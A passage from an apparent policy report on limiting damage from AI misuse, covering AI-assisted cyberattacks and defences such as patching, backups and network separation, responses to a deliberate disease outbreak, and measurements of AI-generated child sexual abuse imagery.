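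Police and court records give more direct evidence of attacks. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. The count includes only plots that had come to light, so the true number may be higher. In some cases, such as that of a teenager arrested in Montreal in August, the police allegations remain untested.

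Investigators often can't separate AI's contribution from everything else a suspect used. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* cites an Indian charge sheet from May 2026 over a bombing in Delhi six months earlier. The main suspect had reportedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. ChatGPT may have saved the suspect only a few hours if the videos alone would have been enough, or it may have made the bomb possible if they left out something essential. A court can convict without deciding which of these is true.

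## Limiting and repairing damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

After a cyberattack shuts down its computers, a hospital has to stop the attackers from getting further and then restore its systems. Most methods for doing this are older than today's AI models, and faster, cheaper attacks now strain them.

### What each measure does to the loss

Suppose criminals attack the hospital with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so their owner can't read them. The criminals offer to sell the key, and they often copy the files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies.

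Patching, which means installing the software maker's repair for a known flaw, stops criminals from using that flaw. They then have to find another way in or pick another victim. Patching doesn't help if they log in with a stolen password or use a flaw the maker hasn't repaired yet.

If criminals get in, separate networks limit how far the damage spreads. A hospital can keep its payroll, pharmacy and scanners on different networks and allow only the few connections that staff need. Criminals who break into payroll may delay everyone's wages without reaching the scanners. The hospital then has fewer machines to rebuild, and its staff have more time to notice the intruders.

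Backups shorten the outage, though they can't undo the theft of records. The hospital copies its records every night and keeps at least one copy offline, where an intruder can't encrypt or delete it. Staff also have to practise restoring from the copies, because some may be incomplete and rebuilding hundreds of machines can take much longer than expected.

A rehearsed plan helps hospital staff make decisions faster during an attack. Disconnecting the whole network may stop the attack, but it also stops much of the hospital's work, and a junior technician on the night shift may not dare to do it. The plan can name who can order a disconnection, which systems to restore first, and how wards should work on paper in the meantime. Staff need a printed copy because they may not be able to open the digital one.

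Faster attacks are a problem mainly for patching and decision-making, because defenders must do both before the intruder acts. Separate networks and offline backups lose less of their value because they are already in place when the attack begins. Cheaper attacks let criminals target small organisations that were not previously worth the effort, and many victims may need the same few recovery specialists in the same week.

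### More attacks on familiar weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, has seen both changes. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), three NCSC officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software, originally written for authorised security tests, that lets an AI model carry out many steps of an attack with little supervision. They combined it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

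The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that officials think good security practice can prevent nearly everything they have seen. The attacks are easy to notice because the software tries so many things in quick succession. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that they may become harder to notice if attackers start using quieter tools.

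This supports the case for relying on downstream defences, since none of the recommended measures requires control over anyone's model. But it rests on the judgement of officials who handle incidents, not on an experiment. The NCSC also sees only the attacks that somebody notices and reports, so its sample probably overrepresents attacks that are easy to detect.

The agency says that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. Organisations that adopt the scheme probably take more care in other ways too, so the controls may account for only part of the difference.

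The bigger difficulty is that organisations often didn't follow good practice even before AI, when it could also have prevented many attacks. Attackers now exploit the resulting weaknesses sooner. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. A security team that reviews its alerts every morning would probably have responded too late.

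The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) notes that experts had not then seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is consistent with the agency's later finding, because attackers can do more damage with old weaknesses before they make much use of new ones. The Japanese breach reports and the FBI's warning point to a rise in the same months.

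Attackers may not depend on familiar weaknesses for much longer. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest test network built by the AI Security Institute. The network contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. Defenders can't patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so if copied models reach this level, they will have to rely more on separate networks, backups and quick decisions.

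### Whether patches arrive in time

Three companies have measured parts of the race between attackers and the people who install patches. VulnCheck tracks software flaws and evidence that attackers use them, while CrowdStrike investigates attacks. Verizon, an American telecoms company, studied repairs to the devices that connect organisations to the internet in its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the VulnCheck and CrowdStrike figures.

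| Collected by | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation | 120 days in 2025; 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Share of exploitation using public demonstration code that occurred within 48 hours of the code's release | 88% |
| Verizon | Median time to fully repair exploited flaws in internet-facing devices | 32 days, with about 54% fully repaired during the year |

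An organisation that needs 32 days may still be too slow, even though the median time to exploitation in VulnCheck's data is 80 days, because half of the exploited flaws were exploited sooner than that. Defenders may have even less time once somebody publishes working code, as CrowdStrike's figure shows. Verizon's data are older than VulnCheck's, and the three companies did not study the same flaws.

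The slowest repairs matter most. An organisation that patches 499 of its 500 machines has done well on average, but an attacker who can easily check all 500 will find the unpatched one. In Verizon's data, nearly half of the flaws were still not fully repaired by the end of the year.

The journalist Nicole Perlroth gives a more alarming figure, a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, which means that attackers on average used a flaw seven days before its publication. This doesn't necessarily contradict VulnCheck, because a few flaws that attackers had secretly used for years can pull the mean below zero while the median stays at 80 days.

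The fall from 120 to 80 days doesn't prove that AI made attackers faster. VulnCheck may have become better at noticing exploitation. If the company groups flaws by publication date, a recent group will also look faster than it is, because the flaws that take longest to exploit haven't been exploited yet. Even if the whole fall is real, AI is only one possible cause. Defenders have to install patches sooner in any case.

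### More flaws than people can repair

Software makers and researchers publish flaws in a common catalogue, which gives each one a number called a CVE. On 13 November 2026 the year's count passed 100,000, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The count for October was 17,049, nearly four times that of October 2025. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, almost 20 times the number in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

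AI is probably the main reason for the increase. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI-assisted searching accounts for most of it. However, the catalogue doesn't record whether AI found a flaw, and IBM, which counted a 578% rise across four large groups of software, cautioned that its data don't establish a cause.

Finding software flaws with AI helps defenders only if someone fixes them, and AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing patches. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look, so customers that are slow to install it, such as a hospital, may be less safe than if nobody had found the flaw.

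Counting flaws overstates the danger. Bressers counted 1,363 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, about 1.4% of the 100,000. Another analysis found that the set of flaws needing urgent attention had hardly grown. If a company receives 500 patches in a month and the same share applies, only about seven fix flaws that attackers will use. The company doesn't know which seven, so it has to install many more, but it can start with flaws already known to be exploited and with machines exposed to the internet.

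That method works less well if cheap AI makes more flaws worth exploiting. Criminals used to ignore many flaws because an expert would have needed weeks to turn each one into a working attack. If a model can do it overnight for a few dollars, attackers may exploit a larger share of flaws, and a list of those exploited in the past will be a worse guide to which ones they will use next.

Large companies can hire people to clear some of the backlog. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A town's water company cannot hire on that scale. The "defender's window", in which defenders have better models than attackers, may therefore mainly help the organisations that already had the most security staff.

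Hurried patches can also cause outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked failed patches to outages in November 2026 at several large American banks and on an internal National Security Agency network. Microsoft traced a failure of almost 24 hours to a bug in a July update. Patches didn't cause every outage that month, though. American flights stopped for more than four hours while a contractor was replacing copper cables.

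A bank that skips its usual tests to follow the advice to patch within hours may break the software that moves its customers' money, but running every test gives attackers more time. The bank can reduce both risks by installing the patch on a few machines first, watching them for an hour or two, and keeping a quick way to undo the change. This is harder for a hospital with only one machine of each kind.

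Some people in cybersecurity expect the surge to pass. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks discoveries will peak, then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but clears the undergrowth. Both forecasts depend on programmers, who now write much of their code with AI, not adding flaws as fast as they remove them. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, says AI is already more valuable to defenders than to attackers. The NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defences are still immature.

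Old equipment may never get a patch. A controller in a waterworks can outlast the company that made it, and the operator may be unable to stop the pumps for an update. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress that improving computer systems are making such equipment age much faster. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for long-standing weaknesses in British organisations. AI can list these weaknesses in minutes, but the owner still has to replace the equipment or keep it on a separate network.

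### Recovery with and without backups

The best public data on recovery come from surveys of victims. For *The State of Ransomware 2025*, the security company Sophos surveyed 3,400 IT and security managers whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. About 53% of the organisations had fully recovered within a week, up from 35% in the previous survey. The average cost of recovery, excluding ransoms, fell from $2.73 million to $1.53 million.

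The share of victims that used backups to restore encrypted data fell to 54%, the lowest in six years, so better backups are not an obvious explanation. Sophos also surveyed different organisations each year, and companies that collapsed after an attack are unlikely to have answered. The survey was done in early 2025, well before the attacks that the NCSC reported, so it can't show how victims recover from fast, AI-assisted attacks.

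In a 2024 Sophos survey of 2,974 organisations that had been attacked, 94% said the attackers had tried to damage their backups. A little over half of those attempts succeeded.

| Outcome | Attackers damaged the backups | Backups survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fully recovered within a week | 26% | 46% |
| Median recovery cost | $3 million | $375,000 |
| Paid the ransom | 67% | 36% |

Backups almost certainly caused some of the eightfold difference in cost, since a company with clean copies doesn't need to buy the criminals' decryption key, but the difference is too large to credit to backups alone. Criminals who reach the backups have usually got deep into the network, so they may have damaged more of everything else. Victims that protect their backups well may also have better staff and more practice. Sophos's survey doesn't compare companies that suffered equally deep break-ins, which would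 be a fairer test.

Suppose an outage costs a manufacturer £200,000 a day. If tested backups cut it from 20 days to 5 and everything else stayed the same, the total cost would fall from £4 million to £1 million.

- Without usable backups, the outage costs 20 × £200,000 = £4 million.
- With them, it costs 5 × £200,000 = £1 million, so the backups save £3 million.

If the company has a 5% chance of such an attack each year, the backups save it an average of £150,000 a year. They are worth buying if they cost less than that.

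The same backups become more valuable as attacks become more common, but the company doesn't necessarily become safer. Without backups, a 5% annual chance of a £4 million loss gave it an expected loss of £200,000 a year. If cheap AI raises the chance of an attack to 20% and backups cut the loss to £1 million, the expected loss is still £200,000. Backups that cut each loss by three quarters can therefore offset at most a fourfold rise in attacks. If attacks rise further, the company has to stop more of them or recover faster to keep its expected loss from growing.

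Real costs are less regular. Customers may wait a few days and then leave for good, which makes the later days of an outage more expensive. In a hospital, the first hours may be the most dangerous. Stolen data also add a cost that backups don't reduce. If the manufacturer loses another £1 million over stolen customer records, backups cut the total from £5 million to £2 million, a saving of 60% rather than 75%.

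The evidence for rehearsed plans comes mostly from individual cases. In spring 2025, criminals attacked two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, within days of each other. The Co-op shut down parts of its network, and people who said they were the attackers told the BBC that this had locked them out before they could encrypt its systems. The Co-op still lost its members' personal data and had gaps on its shelves. Marks & Spencer could not take online orders for about six weeks. The quick shutdown is a plausible reason why the Co-op recovered sooner, but the companies differed in too many ways to calculate how much it helped.

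### Working without the computers

Essential services such as water systems can't close for a week as a company can, so they need manual ways to keep their most important functions going without computers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on services that protect lives, expects that many effective solutions will come from outside cybersecurity. For example, a full water tower or a generator with enough fuel can keep a hospital going even if an attacker disables its network.

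AI may be making it harder to fall back on manual operation. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) examine how US power, transport and communications companies are coming to depend on AI for their core work. They expect AI to replace human workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. For example, a pumping station may keep its hand-operated valves for decades, but they will be of little use if no one on shift knows which ones to turn.

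AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator relies on a model in a distant data centre, a power cut could disable the model just when the operator needs it to restore power. The operator can prepare by having the staff who would be on duty during a power cut restart part of the grid without the model once a year.

Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and started struggling with cyber threats, as they still do. The paper argues that safeguards are affordable now, while companies are investing heavily in AI, and that changing the systems later may be impractical or far too expensive. The comparison is a persuasive argument against delay, but it is less useful for choosing safeguards because AI systems are changing much faster than the utilities' old controllers did.

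### Who pays

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts. Participants blamed underinvestment in security on incentives more than on a lack of technology, because each firm pays the full cost of its own security while much of the benefit goes to others. They also thought that attackers had so far adopted AI only gradually, but that view was out of date by autumn 2026.

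The manufacturer's backups show how this happens. They save the company an average of £150,000 a year, so it will reject a system that costs £200,000. Suppose its suppliers also lose £100,000 for each day the factory is closed. Avoiding 15 days of outage saves them £1.5 million per attack, or £75,000 a year on average. The backups are therefore worth £225,000 a year to the company and its suppliers combined, which is more than they cost, but the company would lose money by buying them.

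The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover suffered a similar but much larger disruption in 2025, when it stopped production for about five weeks after a cyberattack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers and local businesses. The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to the company. Such help can save jobs, but companies that expect it have less reason to pay for their own preparation.

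Governments can change the incentives by making companies liable for some of the losses that poor security causes, or by refusing to buy from companies that don't meet a standard. Insurers can charge less to customers that test their backups. The experts at the 2025 meeting also suggested that government and industry share the cost. After discussions with nearly 70 people, the OT Cyber Coalition published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* in November 2026, with 18 recommendations for protecting the computers that run industrial equipment. Some of the coalition's members sell such protection and would gain from more spending on it.

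Liability works best on a company that can afford repairs but has chosen not to make them. A small water utility may have to raise its customers' bills or ask for public money to replace 30-year-old controllers, and a fine after an attack would leave it with less to spend on replacing them.

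## Limiting the toll of a deliberate outbreak

Once prevention has failed, a deliberate outbreak is harder to deal with than a cyberattack. Engineers can repair most of the damage from a cyberattack, but deaths are permanent, and a virus keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Even if an AI model helped someone start an outbreak, health officials would respond with much the same measures as in a natural epidemic.

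### A plan in three layers

*Delay, Detect, Defend*, by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), sets out the most complete plan for surviving a deliberate outbreak. It combines measures to make an attack harder, detect one early and stop people from catching the virus.

Delay means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials scarce. Esvelt proposes a treaty to ban the few kinds of experiment that would show which viruses could cause a pandemic, legal liability for institutions whose work leads to a catastrophe, and checks on every DNA order. Universal checks could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold by Esvelt's estimate, but they wouldn't stop a well-resourced group. The threat of punishment may deter governments but not people whose aim is mass death. Delay therefore mainly gives society time to build the other two layers.

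Detection relies on untargeted sequencing of sewage or air filters, especially at airports. Esvelt expects this to reveal even a virus that spreads silently, but it protects nobody unless people act on the result.

The aim of defence is to keep food, water, power, policing and health care running even if a virus kills 90% of the people it infects. In such a pandemic, frightened workers might stay at home, and people who never caught the virus could die because the water supply failed. Esvelt puts protective equipment and cleaner air ahead of medicine, because a virus can spread faster than anyone can test, make and distribute a vaccine. Governments usually put medicine first. For example, more than two thirds of the money requested under one American pandemic plan was for biomedicine.

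Esvelt concludes that these measures could make civilisation "virtually immune" to catastrophic misuse of biology. That depends on products as well as policies. In 2022 nobody made the respirators the plan called for, and the lamps it relied on were expensive.

### What 12 days of warning are worth

Suppose ten people catch a new virus and the number of infections doubles every 4 days. There are 1,280 infections after 28 days and 10,240 after 40. Officials who act on day 28 instead of day 40 act three doublings sooner, so they start with an eighth as many infections. If infections doubled every 2 days, the same 12 days would make a 64-fold difference.

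The eventual number of deaths falls by the same factor if the response makes the outbreak shrink, but may not otherwise. If each infected person infects 0.8 others on average after the response, every current infection leads to four more in total. Acting on day 28 would then leave about 5,000 further infections, compared with about 41,000 after acting on day 40.

If the response only slows the doubling time from 4 days to 12, the outbreak still reaches 10,240 infections, but on day 64 instead of day 40. Hospitals get 24 more days to prepare, though just as many people may eventually fall ill.

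Officials can easily lose the benefit of an early warning by delaying. If ministers spend eight days deciding whether an unfamiliar genetic sequence is a false alarm, infections quadruple. They have reason to hesitate, because closing airports over a laboratory error would be expensive. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) recommends that governments agree in advance which actions an alarm will trigger and how to pay for them. The secretariat, which tracks how quickly the world could produce tests, treatments and vaccines, also finds that systems for starting a response quickly have still not been tested enough.

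A prompt response can fail to stop an outbreak if people spread the infection while they have no symptoms. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average, and half of those infections happen before that person feels ill. If everyone isolates at the first symptom, each person still infects 1.5 others and the outbreak keeps growing. Contact tracing can find some infected people sooner, but influenza often passes to the next person only about two and a half days after infection, which leaves tracers little time.

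Empty stockpiles also delay protection. If respirators arrive 12 days after officials order them, workers are no safer than if the respirators had been in stock and the warning had come 12 days later.

An attacker could also cause outbreaks in several places at once. Ten equal outbreaks produce ten times as many infections as one, which at this growth rate is like losing about 13 days of warning. The affected cities would all need the same experts and supplies, and there might be no unaffected region to send help. Esvelt worries about several viruses spreading together, since each might need its own test and vaccine.

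### Protection that doesn't depend on the virus

How soon a countermeasure can help depends largely on what people did before the outbreak. The times in this table are rough, except the one for COVID-19 vaccines.

| Measure | With preparation | Without preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Days, from a stockpile | Months, while factories expand |
| Cleaner indoor air | No delay, if already installed | Months or years |
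| Tests | Weeks, if an existing test is easy to adapt | Months, for enough rapid tests |
| Treatments | Days, if a stockpiled drug works | Months to test an existing drug; usually years to develop a new one |
| Vaccines | Weeks, if a stockpiled vaccine works; otherwise a goal of 100 days | 332 days for COVID-19, from publication of the genome to the first vaccination outside a trial |

Respirators and air-cleaning equipment don't have to be matched to a particular virus, so governments can buy them before they know which one will spread. Esvelt favours powered respirators, in which a small battery-driven pump pushes filtered air into a mask. Someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. By Esvelt's estimate, a powered respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six of them.

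Even that might be enough to infect someone, and the estimate is very imprecise. It also assumes that people wear the respirator correctly. They could still infect themselves by touching the outside as they take it off, or catch the virus at home from relatives who have no respirator. Esvelt therefore wants a design that people can wear all day, remove safely and talk through with their faces visible.

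About 10% of Americans do work, including health care, that society can't go without for long. Esvelt allows for a larger share, one seventh of the population, and estimates that stockpiling and distributing protective equipment would cost under $300 per person. If that figure is per worker, a country of 350 million people would need 50 million sets and pay up to $15 billion. In 2022, even the best-prepared countries didn't have enough protective equipment for most key workers.

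Cleaner air protects everyone in a room, including people who don't know there is an outbreak. Ventilation and filters remove the virus gradually. After an infected person leaves a room where the air mixes evenly, two air changes an hour take about 70 minutes to remove 90% of the airborne virus, while 20 take about 7 minutes. Aircraft change their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and passengers were considerably less likely to catch COVID-19 on board than in other indoor spaces. Equipping ordinary buildings to the same standard is expensive, and the equipment is often noisy.

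Far-ultraviolet light (roughly 200 to 230 nanometres) could achieve a similar effect without moving more air. It damages viruses, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it barely gets past the outer layer of skin or the film of tears on the eye. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre inactivates about 90% of viruses and bacteria, and a second dose inactivates 90% of the rest.

Esvelt estimated that lamps operating within an American safety limit for skin would inactivate more than 99% of airborne virus in five minutes. They would inactivate only about 5% in the one second a droplet might take to pass between two people talking. The lamps are therefore better at protecting people across a room than people face to face, and Esvelt doubted that the lamps alone could contain a new virus as contagious as measles.

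In 2022 nobody had measured how much these lamps reduced infections in ordinary buildings. Researchers had done few long-term safety studies, and very strong lamps can produce harmful ozone. The lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, so a school with 5,000 square metres of rooms would have paid at least $500,000 a year. Esvelt hoped that employers would eventually pay for cheaper versions to reduce sick leave from common infections, which cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017.

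### Tests and treatments

Testing lets infected people isolate before they feel ill, provided the test detects the infection early enough and they can afford to stay at home. Slovakia tested most of its population with rapid tests in autumn 2020. Pavelka and colleagues reported in *Science* (2021) that the share of people testing positive fell by 58% within a week in counties that held two rounds. The government also restricted the movements of people without a negative result, so testing alone didn't cause the fall.

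Developers of a test for a new virus need samples to check that it works. More than 90% of people consulted for a 2025 review called access to samples a critical constraint, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. The secretariat also finds that approval and production of tests routinely take longer than 100 days. The priority diseases it tracks, excluding COVID-19, received a total of only $17 million for research on tests in the 2024 financial year.

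Esvelt suggests making each positive test more useful with a phone app that warns people when an infection reaches a friend of a friend. They could then take precautions before the virus reached someone they had met, without a general lockdown. The app would work less well where few people have smartphones, and false reports could cause needless alarm.

Doctors can sometimes treat infected people with a drug they already have in stock. In June 2020, roughly five months after scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, Britain's RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Dexamethasone calms a harmful immune reaction and doesn't attack the virus, so it wouldn't necessarily help against a different disease.

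Some newer drugs can prevent infection or illness. The secretariat reports that one dose of a long-lasting influenza drug gave about 76% protection for a whole season in a trial of 5,000 adults. A nasal spray of interferon, a protein that activates the body's defences against viruses, reduced COVID-19 infections by 40% in adults with cancer. Both trials involved known viruses, and the drugs might not work against a new one.

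The secretariat wants at least two drug candidates ready for mid-stage human trials for each of the most dangerous virus families, but few candidates are getting that far. Research funding for treatments fell by 63% in the 2023 financial year and another 39% in 2024, leaving it about 77% below its 2022 level. Much of the fall was in COVID-19 spending, but funding for the other diseases also fell by 31% in 2024. In 2025 the United States closed a network of antiviral research centres that had received about $577 million.

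### Vaccines in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 support, aims to have a vaccine authorised and ready for large-scale production within 100 days of the world recognising a threat. It has similar goals for tests and treatments. In January 2026, its secretariat said the target was "not yet achievable in many areas".

Scientists can design some vaccines within a day of reading a virus's genome. Trials, approval and manufacturing take up most of the 100 days, and distribution takes longer still. An AI model that improves the design without speeding up testing therefore saves little time during an outbreak. It may help more beforehand, by proposing vaccines for whole families of viruses so that researchers can start testing those vaccines now.

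If infections kept doubling every 4 days, ten infections would grow to more than 300 million after 100 days, or 25 doublings. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, but a fast-spreading virus can still infect many people before a vaccine is available. Esvelt points out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of Americans within 100 days of scientists sequencing it. Other measures therefore have to limit the outbreak until enough people are vaccinated.

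A stockpiled vaccine could be available sooner. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models countries with enough vaccine stockpiled for 40%, 60% or 80% of eligible people. The vaccine targets a range of viruses related to the one that causes COVID-19. Countries start using it when deaths pass a chosen threshold and later switch to a more specific vaccine. The stockpile helps only if the next virus belongs to this group and the vaccine works against it.

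Governments' preparations are incomplete even for bird flu, a threat they already know about. By September 2025, at least 20 vaccines against H5 influenza were licensed in at least one country. Manufacturers grow many of them in hens' eggs, so an outbreak among poultry could disrupt vaccine supplies. Governments also stockpile influenza drugs, but nobody has completed human trials of treatments designed for H5 strains.

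Progress elsewhere is slow and depends heavily on American money. Between the secretariat's last two annual assessments, only three vaccine candidates for the priority diseases advanced to a later stage of human trials. In August 2025 the US government ended 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. Some of the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines used mRNA technology.

### How many deaths earlier COVID-19 vaccines might have prevented

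The best evidence that vaccines can reduce deaths on a global scale comes from COVID-19. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, based on officially reported deaths. The study's higher estimate, reported in CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*, is 19.8 million, which also allows for deaths that countries failed to record as COVID-19.

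In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled what would have happened if vaccination had begun on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it did. They fitted their model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, then compared several scenarios up to the end of 2021.

| What changes | Restrictions as they were | Restrictions lifted sooner |
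|---|---|---|
| Vaccination starts 232 days earlier | 8.33 million deaths averted | 5.76 million |
| The same, with more manufacturing and stronger health systems | 11.01 million | 9.20 million |

The 8.33 million is 57% of the estimated deaths in that period. The lower figures in the right-hand column are probably more realistic, because governments with an early vaccine would have wanted to reopen schools and businesses. Of the 8.33 million, about 4.8 million would have been in lower-middle-income countries and 1.33 million in high-income ones. High-income countries gain less in the model because their actual vaccination campaigns had already prevented many deaths.

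The model assumes that an equally good vaccine would have been available in 100 days and that vaccination would have begun at once, but the 100 Days Mission aims only to have a vaccine ready for large-scale production by then. Barnsley and colleagues left out China and acknowledge that earlier vaccination might have changed which variants evolved. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which proposed the 100-day goal, funded the work, though the researchers say they had full freedom over its design.

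According to *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, a more modest change, vaccinating about 25% faster and starting 30 days earlier, could have prevented 31,657 deaths in Rio de Janeiro. That is about 45% of the deaths the study's model predicted after vaccination began. The simulation combined both changes, so the result doesn't show how many deaths the earlier start alone would have prevented.

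None of these estimates applies directly to a deliberate outbreak. Each day saved would be worth more against a deadlier virus, but scientists might not be able to make a vaccine, just as they still have none for HIV.

### Britain prepared for influenza

A country that prepares seriously for an outbreak may still prepare for the wrong disease. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that British planners did not anticipate how widely people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Advice to stay at home when ill could not stop those people from infecting others, and the influenza drugs in the national stockpile didn't work against a coronavirus.

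Mengesha and colleagues' claim that this made the response ineffective is too sweeping, since Britain gave the world's first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial. But by then the virus had been spreading for most of a year, and the country had needed large-scale testing and contact tracing from the start. The UK's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

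Planners can avoid some of this by asking what they would need in many different emergencies, instead of preparing mainly for the most likely one. For example, laboratories that can quickly adapt a test are useful against influenza, a coronavirus or an unfamiliar pathogen. Mengesha and colleagues tried this method on AI-related crises and found that existing institutions could handle parts of the biological scenarios. The trial covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and at most two people rated each, so it mainly demonstrates the method.

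### Whether the same measures would stop an attacker

The secretariat argues that tests, treatments and vaccines for all the priority diseases would protect people "regardless of origin", whether a virus came from a farm or a laboratory. These measures can also be useful if no attack ever happens. Bird flu has killed about half of the more than 950 people with confirmed infections, and it could start a pandemic naturally. A government therefore has good reason to prepare even if it is unsure how much AI adds to the risk of an attack.

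This argument is strongest for measures that work against many diseases. It is weaker for a vaccine against one virus on a list, because an attacker can read pandemic plans. Esvelt expects that capable attackers could get around publicly known vaccines and drugs, so a stockpile may protect people well against natural outbreaks but poorly against a deliberate one.

One study cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. AI could also help defenders find drugs and recognise outbreaks sooner. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and defenders have to test and manufacture a drug before it can protect millions of people.

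Respirators and cleaner air are harder for an attacker to evade than medicines, because they remove or destroy almost any airborne virus. They do less against a disease that spreads through sex or contaminated food, and there is much less evidence for them than for vaccines. A government therefore has to choose between medicines that have saved millions of lives but may not work against the pathogen used, and physical defences that probably would work but that nobody has tested on the necessary scale.

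Waiting for better evidence is risky because buildings take years to refit, but a country that buys too early could spend billions on respirators that workers refuse to wear. A government can start by equipping hospitals and care homes, where infections already kill people every winter, and measure how many fewer people fall ill. Such trials would show whether the equipment works against ordinary infections, but not how well society would cope with several outbreaks at once.

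Even an excellent response comes too late for some people. If a virus kills 10% of the people it infects, and officials notice it after 1,280 infections, about 128 people will die even with no further infections, unless doctors find a treatment in time. Better detection can reduce that number, but not to zero. The case for prevention is therefore stronger for deliberate outbreaks than for most cyberattacks.

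## Sexual image abuse with freely downloadable models

For several years, people have used freely downloadable models to make sexual images of real people, including children. Prevention at the model has already failed for this harm, so websites, regulators and police have had to rely on later defences. Their results are among the few direct tests of those defences, because there is no AI-assisted epidemic to study.

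### Images made offline

Many image models can run on a good home computer, where no company sees the prompts or the results. Casper notes that offenders prefer open models for this reason, as observed by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse.

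People who used Grok, xAI's hosted model, for the same purpose took a greater risk of being caught. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reports that police have arrested a number of them, some because the social network X reported them. When someone runs a private copy of a model, outsiders usually can't detect the abuse until that person shares an image or police search the computer for another reason.

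### What the IWF's counts measure

The IWF recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025, of which 4,586 (about 1%) were AI-generated (IWF, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*). It recorded 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in total, 14% more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026).

*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in those six months, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times that of 2025. The 6,310 covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so it is not comparable with the 8,029.

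These counts include only images that analysts found and assessed, so they leave out any that stay on the maker's computer. They also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, and one person can post many images of the same child. Analysts have to recognise that AI made an image before they can count it as such, and the IWF finds that some now look like ordinary, badly lit photographs.

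The rise is therefore fairly good evidence that more of this material is reaching the internet. It can't show how many people make the material or how many children are harmed by it. It also can't show whether removal is working, because nobody knows how much more would be online without removal.

### Removing models, apps and payments

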